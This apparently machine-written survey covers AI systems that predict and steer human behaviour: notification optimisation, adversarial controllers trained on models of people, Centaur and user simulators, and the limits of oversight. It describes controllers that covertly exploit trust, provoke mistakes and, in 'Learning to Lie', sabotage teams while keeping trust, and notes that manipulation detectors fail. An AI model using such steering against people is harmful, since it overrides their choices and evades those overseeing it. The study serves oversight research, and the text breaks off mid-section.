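# Ethics and oversight of AI systems that predict and steer human behaviour

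## A system in two parts, one that predicts people and one that steers them

Many AI systems that deal with the public have two parts. One predicts what people will do, and the other uses those predictions to decide what to show them, so that they do more of something the operator wants. Shopping sites and social media feeds work this way, and researchers have built small laboratory versions to find out how much such systems can change people's choices. The ethical questions these systems raise, and the difficulty of overseeing them, depend a good deal on how the two parts work together.

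Phone notifications are a simple example. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, gives each user a daily quota of notifications, and its engineers have published separate papers on when to send them and how to word them. *TIM* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the paper on timing, describes a model that divides the day into equal slots and uses a user's past clicks and viewing to estimate how likely that user is to click a notification in each slot. A separate rule then shares out the quota in proportion to these estimates. If the estimates for three slots are 1%, 2% and 3% and the quota is six, the user gets one notification in the first slot, two in the second and three in the third. In a randomised comparison with evenly spaced notifications, this method raised the click-through rate (the share of notifications that people click) by 1.2% and the number of daily active users by 0.1%. Watch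 time also rose, but by an amount that chance could explain.

*PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes several notification texts for the same video in different styles, such as suspense or practical advice. Another model compares the texts in pairs and estimates which would draw more clicks. The engineers trained it on small live tests in which different users got different texts for the same video, and it picks the better text about 74% of the time. The system then sends the top-scoring text. The click-through rate rose by 14% on the notifications that the system rewrote. Because the model forecasts clicks for a video's whole audience, the wording isn't tailored to each user in the way that the hour of sending is.

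The part that makes the forecast is a *predictor*. It takes a person's history and situation and outputs what the person will probably do, choose or believe next. The part that picks the hour or the text is a *controller*. It chooses what the person sees, hears or is offered in order to maximise a number called the *objective*, in these cases clicks. *Steering* means choosing inputs to a person because the predictor estimates they will move the person's behaviour or beliefs in a set direction, whether or not the person benefits. A reminder that gets someone to take their medicine is steering, and so is a well-targeted scam. This definition does not settle when steering amounts to manipulation, which philosophers dispute. Studies use many names for the two parts, including "learner model" and "adversary".

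### The set-up in symbols

Write *h* for a person's history, *u* for what the system outputs and *a* for what the person then does. The predictor estimates p(a | h, u), the probability of action *a* given that history and that output. The objective assigns each action a score r(a), for example 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The controller then picks

u* = the u that maximises Σₐ p(a | h, u) · r(a).

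The system estimates the average score to expect from each output it could produce, then produces the one with the highest. Real systems add penalties and limits. Kuaishou's timing rule maximises expected clicks minus a penalty for crowding many notifications into one time slot. Without the penalty, the highest-scoring plan would put the whole quota into the most promising slot.

The model conditions on *u* as well as *h* because a controller can't use a forecast from *h* alone to choose what to send. The estimate also has to describe what would happen if the system sent *u*, which may differ from what has usually accompanied *u* in the past. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem at Twitter. The company's records showed that people who had opened several notifications in a row were more likely than usual to open the next. Perhaps good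 notifications build trust, in which case a more selective controller would raise future opens. Or perhaps some people ignore their phones on weekdays and open everything at weekends, and being more selective would gain nothing. The team couldn't tell which from the records, so they added a parameter for the share of the correlation to treat as causal and tried several values on live users.

Their objective also counted opens beyond the next one. It was the expected sum of γⁱyᵢ over all future notifications, where yᵢ is 1 if the user opens notification *i* and 0 if not, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later opens count. When γ is 0, the best policy is to send everything, because users can't open a notification they never receive. When γ is higher, it can be better to hold a dull one back. Over 33 days, the best version sent 5.8% fewer notifications than the company's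 existing rule and had an open rate 8% higher, with slightly more daily users. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the formula is only a proxy for value to the user, because someone can open a notification and get nothing from it.

So far predicting and steering look like cleanly separate jobs. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, show that the line is thinner than that, because a forecast that people respond to can itself steer them. If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, and the site therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Suppose a firm replaces its current model φ with a new model θ. Write D(φ) for the data people generate under the current model and D(θ) for the data they will generate under the new one. The new model's error once in use is then

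Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Risk(θ, D(φ)) measures how badly the new model fits people as they behave now, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket measures how much harder or easier people become to predict once the new model is running. When a firm reduces the bracket, its error falls because people have changed, which is steering. The error measured after launch is the sum of the two terms, so a low total alone doesn't show whether it came from learning or steering.

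### Two ways of joining the parts

Builders can let the controller practise before anyone uses it. They train a predictor on records of real behaviour, fix its parameters, and have the controller try outputs on it many thousands of times. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to increase its total reward. This suits steering because a choice made now may bring its reward only several steps later. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained controllers this way for three laboratory tasks and then tested them on volunteers. Twitter's model of its users was simple enough that the team could compute the best policy directly in a few minutes, without trial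 and error. They stored the policy as a table of the minimum predicted chance of opening required to send a notification, for each type of user and each sequence of opened or ignored notifications.

The alternative is to search the predictor's scores at the moment of use, so the controller needs no training. It collects the options, gets a score for each and picks the best, as Kuaishou's text selection does. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), most recommender systems have the same core, in which a model scores a large set of items for a user and the system shows the highest-scoring ones in descending order. A simple search considers only the next response and can do no better than the best option on the list.

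That limit is also, in some ways, a safeguard. Bie and colleagues explored training the text-writing model directly against the click predictor but have postponed doing so. Clicks jump when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number, and a model trained on that signal could learn to insert such details even when the video doesn't contain them.

### Open loops, closed loops and the thermostat

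An open-loop controller follows a plan fixed in advance, while a closed-loop controller reacts to what the person has just done. Within a single day, Kuaishou's timing rule is open-loop with respect to the user, because it relies on forecasts from earlier days and a click in the morning does not change the plan for the afternoon. Twitter's system is closed-loop, because each notification the user opens or ignores changes the threshold for the next one.

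Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, tested how much it helps to react to each choice, using a simulated learner that chose between two options 100 times. A designer had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option and wanted the learner to favour one option. Putting that option's rewards at the start and the other's at the end, as intuition might suggest, got the learner to pick it 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. A fixed schedule optimised with a mathematical model of the learner reached 64%, and a controller that adapted to each choice reached 70%. When Dan and Loewenstein optimised both for the wrong model of learning, the fixed schedule fell to 53% and the adaptive controller to 52%, so reacting to each choice did not make up for a bad predictor. These simulations involved no people, so the percentages are not estimates for humans.

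Closed-loop control is much older than AI, and its standard example is the thermostat. Rosenberg (2026) uses it in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* to explain his concern about AI glasses. In a heated house, the house is the controlled system, the thermometer is the sensor, the thermostat is the controller and the homeowner sets the target. With AI glasses, the controlled system is a person. The sensors record the person's behaviour, which for glasses could include gaze and facial expression. The controller is a generative AI system, and the target is an "influence objective" that a sponsor may have paid for. The system influences the person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg gives the hypothetical example of a computer-generated couple at the next café table who praise a car until the wearer takes an interest. The same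 four steps describe Twitter's notification filter reasonably well, although its sensor is far weaker and its messages are far duller.

When the controlled system is a person, someone else may set the target, whereas in the house it is set by someone who lives there. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and treats the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening as only one of its requirements. By that definition, a notification system can have an excellent loop without giving its user any say in the goal. The user's only remaining control is to turn notifications off, which is why Yang and colleagues tracked how many people did so. They found no clear change.

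Unlike a house being heated, a person can develop new preferences in response to being steered. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the user's side of the loop with two equations, x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t)) and b(t) = g(x(t), y(t)) in slightly simplified notation, where *x* is the user's internal state, *y* the recommended content and *b* the user's behaviour. The content affects both the user's current behaviour and their next internal state, and the behaviour becomes new training data for the predictor. Whether such a loop is stable depends partly on the objective. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, proved for a mathematical model of a recommender that suitable weights on engagement, polarisation and stability of preferences keep the loop stable. If the objective rewards engagement too heavily, the loop can become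 unstable.

### Why engineers separate the parts, and when they do not

A thermostat works without a predictor because it can easily switch on a heater and wait for the result. Training a controller on people is slow and expensive. Dezfouli and colleagues judged it unfeasible for their controllers, which they trained for hundreds of thousands of steps. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) reports the same problem for reinforcement learning with people in the loop, and adds that even methods designed to need less data require repeated user studies to tune. Duolingo, the language-learning company, is an exception. It used to pick its practice reminders at random from a pool, then switched to bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and shifting towards those that work. Each trial takes only one reminder, and Duolingo has released data on 200 million reminders from a 35-day period, each with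 a record of whether the user responded within two hours. Few other settings provide feedback this easily or quickly.

A separate predictor can also be reused. In an investment game in Dezfouli and colleagues' study, a volunteer gave money to a partner played by the controller, the sum tripled, and the controller decided how much to return. The researchers used the same predictor of how people invest to train two controllers, one to keep as much as possible and the other to make the two players' earnings equal, and they needed no new training data to change the objective. Each controller moved volunteers towards its goal.

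This convenience makes oversight harder. An inspector who examined the predictor in that game would find the same model of how people invest behind both the greedy controller and the fair one. Kuaishou's timing rule is a line of arithmetic that would work just as well for spacing out medicine reminders. The predictor contains the information about what moves people and the objective sets the purpose, so each part can look harmless by itself. Certifying that the predictor is accurate does not help much either. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even perfect scores would not give creators a fair share of attention, because ranking concentrates attention at the top of the list and turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility.

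Still, a system is easier to inspect when prediction and steering are separate parts. Dezfouli and colleagues could run their controllers against the predictor and watch which tactics emerged. O'Brien and colleagues mention another approach, "model-free" reinforcement learning, which searches for the best policy directly without building an explicit model of the user. Such a system may learn about human behaviour, but it contains no explicit p(a | h, u) that an inspector could check. Commercial designs may be moving the same way. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a generative architecture that Kuaishou tested against its existing multistage notification pipeline. The first version raised the click-through rate by 1.0% and daily active users by 0.13%. It is hard to judge from outside how far such a product has merged prediction and steering. In the extreme case, a chatbot trained end to end on sales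 would take in a conversation and produce the next sentence. Any forecast of the customer's reply would be implicit in its weights, so an inspector would have to rely mostly on the chatbot's behaviour.

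## How models that predict human behaviour are built and tested

If the predictor is a separate part of a system, an inspector can test it without running the rest of the system. Predictors range from an equation with two adjustable numbers to a language model with 70 billion, but researchers test most of them the same way. They give the model a record of what a person has seen and done up to some moment, note the probability it assigns to each possible next action, and compare those probabilities with what the person did.

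### Learning rules written by hand

Psychologists often study choice with a task called a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A person repeatedly picks one of two buttons without knowing how likely each is to give a reward. Q-learning is a simple model of how people behave in this task. It uses the person's choices and rewards so far to predict how likely they are to pick each button on the next trial.

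The model keeps a running value Q for each button. After the person presses button *a* and receives a reward *r* (1 or 0), the value of that button changes to

Q(a) ← (1 − φ) · Q(a) + φ · r,

where φ, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far a single result moves the value. The other button's value stays as it was. The probability that the person presses *a* next is then

π(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(b)),

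where the sum runs over both buttons and β sets how strongly the values drive the choice. With β near 0 the model predicts coin-tossing, and with a large β it predicts that the person will almost always press the button with the higher value.

Suppose φ is 0.5, β is 2.5 and both values start at 0.5, so the first prediction is 50% for each button. The person presses left and wins. The value of left rises to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the predicted chance of another left press rises to 65%. The person presses left again and wins nothing. The value of left drops to 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375, below the untried button's 0.5, and the predicted chance of left falls to 42%.

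Researchers score the model by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each action the person took, reversing the sign and averaging over trials. The result is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. In the example, the model gave the two presses probabilities of 50% and 65%, which score 0.69 and 0.43 and average 0.56. If the person had switched to the right button on the second trial, that trial would have scored 1.05. Counting how often the model's top guess was right is simpler, but it counts a 51% guess and a 99% guess the same. Fitting the model means searching for the φ and β that give the lowest score.

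CATIE, a rival model of the same kind of task, comes from *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017). It assumes that people look for patterns, so it bases its forecast on similarities between present and past situations, and it allows for surprises that prompt people to change course. The paper supports the model with an odd reaction to rare wins. After a risky choice pays off, the chance that people take the risk again is fairly high on the next trial, lowest on the second, and then climbs for about 15 trials before falling again. In Q-learning, the influence of one win only fades. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the learner followed Q-learning, so CATIE was the wrong model.

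### Networks that learn the rule from data

A hand-written rule can be wrong in ways that adjusting its parameters cannot fix. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had 101 people press two buttons to win chocolates or crackers. About a third had depression, a third had bipolar disorder and a third had neither. People in the healthy and depressed groups were less likely to repeat a press straight after a reward. Q-learning predicts the opposite whatever the values of φ and β, because a reward always raises the value of the button that produced it.

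The team instead trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one trial to the next. On each trial its input is the last press and whether it paid, and its output is the probability of each button. Training adjusts the network's weights, Θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

L(Θ) = Σ_s Σ_t ln π_t(a_t^s),

where a_t^s is what person *s* did on trial *t*. Apart from the sign and the averaging, this is the score from the worked example, so the network and Q-learning compete on equal terms. The difference is in their flexibility. Q-learning has two parameters, and the network that worked best for the healthy group had 580.

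A network with so many parameters can memorise the people it learns from, so the team stopped training early and tested each network on a person left out of its training, repeating this until every person had been left out. The network beat Q-learning and the best of the other conventional models, the latter by 0.07 to 0.13 per choice, depending on the group. It had learned, for example, that people tended to switch back and forth between the buttons, which the best conventional model had missed.

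The researchers fixed the network's weights after training, which makes it a frozen predictor. It still adapts to each person because its memory changes after every press. This makes it convenient for training a controller. However, nobody can read the learning rule from the weights, and each new task needs its own data and its own network.

### One model for many experiments

Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), is an attempt to remove the second of these limits. The researchers collected data from 160 psychology experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, and rewrote every session as plain text. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what the person saw, chose and received on each trial. They used this collection, called Psych-101, to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, an open language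 model from Meta, to predict the participants' choices.

The researchers left Llama's parameters fixed and added small trainable matrices to its layers. A layer that computed XW from its input X now computes XW + αXL₁L₂. The matrices L₁ and L₂ have an inner dimension of just 8, so they add 0.15% to Llama's parameter count. Only the participants' choices counted towards the training loss, so training did not optimise the model to complete the instructions. Training took about five days on one high-end graphics processor.

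Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on people and tasks that were not in its training data, and compared it with the original Llama and with specialised models psychologists had written for particular tasks.

| New to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people, in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
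| The number of options (three instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. It predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that had one. However, the comparison puts the specialised models at some disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately, and here they used one set of parameters for everyone.

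Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what its scores show. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu suggest that the model may predict people's choices from their earlier choices and largely ignore the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested this on four tasks. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to output the letter J every time, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. A model that followed the order would have answered J each time. When they deleted everything except the sequence of keys people had pressed, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on two tasks. It predicted best with the full text, so it makes some use of the context.

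This matters more for steering than for psychology, because a controller can't use a forecast based only on history, however accurate it is on past records.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a finer version of the test on smaller models they had trained in the same way as Centaur. They kept the layout of each transcript but blanked out what people had seen and what they had won. This removed about 76% of what the models had gained from training and pushed them below chance. Choice history alone therefore can't explain the performance of models built like Centaur, although the result comes from smaller models.

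Another objection is that a model that predicts people's choices well may not behave like them when it runs by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a bandit task in which the good and bad options swap halfway through. A model that always predicts "same as last time" will be right on most trials, because people mostly repeat their choices. But when it makes its own choices, it will stay with its first option even after the swap. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but when the researchers fed its own choices back to it, it adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all.

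The two teams disagree about another bandit task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on this task with its own earlier choices as input, and reported an average score of 54.1 against 52.8 for people, with a similar amount of exploration. Namazova and colleagues examined how the choices changed from trial to trial and did not find the human pattern. Both can be right, since different sequences of choices can produce similar totals. Anyone who wants to train a controller on a simulated person needs the sequence to resemble a real person's.

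Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, reported that the AI model Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Others object that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it, a complaint reflected in the title of *Centaur: A model without a theory*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that matches people's behaviour also shares their mental processes. An operator who only wants a forecast can ignore these objections, but probably not the memory result, which shows how far the model can stray from human behaviour in a situation it was not trained on.

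A year later, Binz, Akata and colleagues, including much of the Centaur team, returned to the question of new situations in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They built a larger collection, Psych-201, with about 208,000 participants. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur matched people better than an untuned model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This reasonably answers the criticism that Centaur had merely memorised its training experiments, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when it runs alone. On that point, *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes recent versions as producing data that is often hard to tell from human data, but says they still need continual checks against people the model has not seen.

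Such models have also become much cheaper. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, each of which took between 3 and 49 hours to train on one processor. They found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters can match a 70-billion-parameter Centaur at predicting how new people behave in familiar experiments. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, size mattered a great deal, and only three of the fourteen models beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter language model that had not been trained on Psych-101. A small firm could therefore afford a good predictor for a situation it has plenty of data on, but should not expect it to work as well in a new one.

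Other groups have changed the data instead of the size. Oh and Gobet list Be.FM, which draws on behavioural science literature; Socrates, which uses large social surveys with demographic details; and HumanLLM, which uses social media posts. These sources are closer than button presses to what a commercial operator would want to predict.

### Language models that play the user

Chatbot developers often need a conversation partner for their chatbot, and they commonly tell a second language model to play a customer. This model, called a simulated user, is given a goal and the conversation so far, and it writes the customer's next message.

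There is some reason to doubt that an assistant is the right model for simulating customers. Developers make an assistant by further training a raw language model, which has learned only to continue text. Binz and colleagues found in Psych-201 that this extra training makes models worse at predicting people in every kind of experiment they examined. The average gap between the raw model and the assistant was small, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations across four generations of Qwen, a Chinese family of open models.

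Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with real people. They took 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, from a benchmark that normally uses a simulated customer. They had 451 people play the customers instead, with the same AI agent serving them.

The index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six parts. Four measure customers' behaviour: their style, how much information they give at once, how they seek clarification and how they react to mistakes. The score for each trait is 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. If 10% of people's messages expressed doubt and 5% of a simulator's did, the simulator would score 67 on that trait. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and with human customers, and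 the sixth compares the ratings the two groups of customers give afterwards.

The best simulator, built on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too polite and too uniform, and they gave all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they changed their approach without complaint, whereas people objected. The agent therefore succeeded more often than it did with people, an effect that Zhou and colleagues call "easy mode". The simulators also rated the agent too generously afterwards. GPT-5.1's overall rating, for example, was too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

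The human participants in this comparison were paid to act out a customer's instructions and had no flight of their own to lose, so real customers might differ from the simulators even more than the participants did.

Another way to judge a simulated user is to test the assistants trained with it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users and then asked 283 people to compare the results. Training against a language model told to play a user had no measurable benefit, as people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time. When the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

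The fine-tuning recipe came from UserLM, a simulator that scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the ordinary models told to play a user. The tasks and model sizes differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a simulator that resembles people more closely may not be more useful for training. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) also judges models by their usefulness, ranking models of choice by how well they help an experimenter shape behaviour.

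### Predicting whether a conversation will change someone's mind

Models of how people respond to a persuasive system predict changes in belief. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or benign. Before and after the conversation, each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial.

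The researchers then gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that weights large misses heavily, was 20 to 22 points.

That error is large compared with how much people varied. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everybody would also give an error of about 22. The best model, GPT-4o, had an error of 20. The models' predictions therefore distinguished to some extent between people who had moved more and those who had moved less, but they were hardly better than a constant guess at predicting how far a given person had moved. All four models are well behind the current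 frontier, and a newer one may do better.

The models' task was also easier than a controller's, because they read the finished conversation, including all the person's replies, while a controller has to forecast the effect of a message before sending it. But the models had not been trained for this task, and a predictor trained on thousands of measured belief changes could be more accurate.

Shen and colleagues also ran prompts from earlier studies of manipulation detection on the same conversations, and nearly all the resulting scores had no detectable relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The exception, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14 with belief change. These tools classify language, and manipulative language may not change the reader's beliefs. An overseer who wants to know whether a chatbot is changing people's beliefs therefore has to measure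 those beliefs directly.

### Accuracy for a population and accuracy for one person

If half of a shop's customers always buy tea and half always buy coffee, a predictor that gives every customer a 50% chance of buying tea matches the population exactly but can't tell which customers will buy tea. Zhou and colleagues' behaviour scores have this limitation because they compare the average simulated user with the average person. The log-likelihood is stricter because it is based on the probability the model gave to each person's actual choice. The tea-and-coffee predictor would receive a penalty of 0.69 per purchase. But researchers then average the log-likelihood over everyone, so a model can score well overall and still predict some people badly.

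In two studies, telling the model about the person did little to close the gap. Binz and colleagues added age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results to Psych-201 where they had them. The benefit ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. When Shen and colleagues added demographics and personality scores to their belief predictions, one of the four models improved noticeably and the others hardly changed.

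A person's own past behaviour is more useful. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people complete several kinds of task, including bandits, gambles and sharing money with others. They trained a model to predict what someone would do in one task from what the same person had done in another. When it predicted bandit choices from an unrelated kind of task, it scored 0.79, against 0.83 for a version of Centaur (lower is better), which means it gave about 4% more probability to the choices people made. This modest gain disappeared without the right person's history, so it reflects something individual.

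Models built from longer and richer records may predict people better. *The AI interviewer* summarises work by Park and colleagues, who built more than 1,000 agents, each from an interview with a different person. The agents matched their subjects' answers to a large social survey almost as well as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Survey answers are fairly stable, though, whereas a choice between two buttons may be partly random even to the person making it, in which case no model could predict it correctly every time.

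The kind of accuracy a predictor needs depends on the controller that uses it. Accuracy across the population is enough for Kuaishou's notification texts, which are not tailored to individual users. A system that adapts its arguments to one customer needs accurate predictions for that customer, and its builders can establish that accuracy only by reporting results separately for each person, using people who were not in the predictor's training data.

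## How a controller learns to steer people by practising on a model of them

For each of their three laboratory tasks, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a predictor to people playing the ordinary version. They then froze the predictor, trained a controller against it, and tested the controller on new volunteers.

### Hiding rewards in a choice between two squares

The choice task follows the rules of Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, with 100 choices and exactly 25 rewards on each option. A person clicks one of two squares and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each click, the controller decides whether each square will pay, and it can't change this afterwards. Its objective is the number of clicks on one particular square, the target. The controller's problem is therefore to

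maximise E[Σₜ 1(aₜ = target)] subject to Σₜ rₜ(target) = Σₜ rₜ(other) = 25.

Here aₜ is the person's click on trial *t*, 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and rₜ is 1 if the square carries a reward on that trial. To enforce the limit, the software stops assigning rewards to a square once it has had 25. If a square has had only 15 by trial 90, the software assigns it a reward on every one of the last ten trials.

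A reward counts towards the 25 whether or not the person finds it, and people see only the result for the square they clicked. If a person has an 80% chance of clicking the target, a reward on the other square has an 80% chance of going unseen. If the controller places all 25 of that square's rewards at such moments, the person will find only about five of them.

The team trained the predictor, a small recurrent network, on sessions from 484 people, which Dan and Loewenstein had published for a competition.

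The controller is also a neural network. On each simulated trial it receives the predictor's internal memory, the probability the predictor gives to each click, the trial number and the number of rewards used so far. It has four possible moves, which are to reward both squares, neither, only the target or only the other one. For each move it estimates a value, V, which is roughly the number of target clicks to expect from that point on. After the simulated person clicks, training shifts the estimate for the chosen move towards

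1(aₜ = target) + (the highest V available on the next trial).

The second term gives credit to moves that pay off only later.

The team tried 18 combinations of training settings. They tested each at nine points, from 100,000 to 900,000 training steps, running 2,000 simulated sessions each time, and kept the controller with the highest average score. These tests alone took 324,000 simulated sessions, or more than 32 million clicks.

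When the controller is tested on real people, they make the choices instead of the predictor. The predictor updates its memory after each click, and the controller uses that memory to set the next rewards. The 157 people in the test chose the target on 70% of trials, although both squares carried the same number of rewards. The rate in simulation was 76.4%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the rate may have been lower in the test because the participants differed from the people whose data trained the predictor.

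The team ran more simulated sessions to see how the controller steered choices towards the target. It began by rewarding the target on trial after trial. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the controller assigned rewards to the other square, where the person was unlikely to find them. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved some rewards for later and hardly affected the person's choices. If the person strayed to the other square, the controller briefly rewarded the target more often until they came back.

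After an unrewarded click on the non-target square, some simulated people usually went back to the target on the next trial. The controller therefore put a reward on the non-target square on that trial, when they would probably miss it. It learned this tactic from a regularity in the predictor, without anyone programming it, and the tactic would work on real people only if they alternated in the same way.

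A preliminary experiment shows that a controller's tactics depend largely on the learner it practised on. The team replaced people with 1,000 simulated learners that followed the Q-learning rule, and trained a predictor and a controller on them without using knowledge of that rule. The controller got the learners to pick the target 73% of the time by giving the target a few early rewards and holding back nearly all of the other square's rewards until late in the session. When the team swapped the controllers, the one that had practised on Q-learning got the model of human choice to pick the target only 58% of the time, and the one that had practised on the human model got the Q-learners to pick it 55% of the time.

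### Provoking mistakes without watching the person

In the response task, people see 350 shapes one after another. They press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, but not for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. Exactly 90% of the shapes are common, so 35 are rare. The controller chooses only the order of the shapes, and its objective is to maximise the number of mistakes people make.

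This controller is open-loop, meaning that it receives the trial number and the count of each shape so far, but nothing about the person's responses. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the predictor on 770 people who saw the shapes in random order and tested the controller on 139 others. People made an average of 9.5 mistakes when the order was random and 11.7 when the controller chose it, an increase of 23%. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more mistakes, so the figures understate the controller's effect if it caused some people to reach that number.

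People hold back less reliably as the task goes on, and the controller placed more of the rare shapes towards the end. It did not put all of them there, probably because people can stay alert when they only need to for a short stretch. The controller increased mistakes using only a predictor of the average person, with no data on the individual. The effect was smaller than in the choice task, but the controller had much less information.

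### Building trust in order to spend it or share it

The investment game has ten rounds, and the controller plays the volunteer's partner. In each round the volunteer can invest up to 20 units. The investment is tripled, and the controller can return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. If the volunteer invests *x* and the controller returns *R*, the volunteer ends the round with 20 − *x* + *R* and the controller with 3*x* − *R*. They end up equal when *R* = 2*x* − 10. If the volunteer invests 10, the controller has to return 10 of its 30 units, which leaves each with 20. If the volunteer invests 20, the controller has to return 30 of its 60, which leaves each with 30. If the volunteer invests less than 5, an equal split is impossible, because the controller ends up with less even if it returns nothing.

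Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the predictor to 232 people whose partner returned random amounts. These people tended to invest more after a generous repayment. The greedy controller's reward in each round was 3x − R. The fair controller received a reward only in the last round, equal to minus the gap between the two sides' total earnings.

The greedy controller started with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a volunteer invested very little at the start, it repaid as much as 75% to encourage larger sums. The fair controller also started generously when investments were low, but later it repaid roughly in proportion to what people invested, and investments rose over the game. Someone watching only the opening rounds would have trouble telling the two apart. In tests with 209 people, the greedy controller earned more than a partner returning random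 amounts. The fair controller, tested with 155 people, left a smaller gap between its earnings and the volunteer's than either the greedy controller or the random partner did. Both controllers did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) applies a similar method to teams in which one member is an AI system trained to do damage. The predictor forecasts how much influence the members will give one another. In one version it is a neural network, and in another it extends an equation that treats trust as a random quantity,

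t ~ Beta(1 + w_s·n_s, 1 + w_f·n_f).

The counts n_s and n_f are the successes and failures that a person has seen from a teammate, and the weights w_s and w_f set how strongly each kind counts. Average trust is the first number in the brackets divided by the sum of the two. With both weights at 1, a teammate with four successes and no failures has an average trust of 5/6, or 83%, and one failure lowers it to 71%. If failures count three times as much, the same failure lowers it to 56%. By practising on such a model, a controller can learn how much influence it will lose by giving a harmful answer. The attacks damaged teams that included people as well as teams of language models.

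### A competition between models and intuition

A trained controller might still do no better than a person applying psychological principles. Dan and Loewenstein announced a competition on the two-squares task to compare steering with quantitative models, which they call "choice engineering", and steering with psychological principles, which they call "choice architecture". Researchers could enter a static track, for schedules fixed in advance, or a dynamic track, for programs that react to each choice, and the announcement treated these as separate competitions. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ static schedules satisfy the 25-reward limit. That is too many to test on people, but a team with a model of choice can search among them by computer.

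The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Each person played against one schedule, and the organisers assigned more people to the schedules that were doing best.

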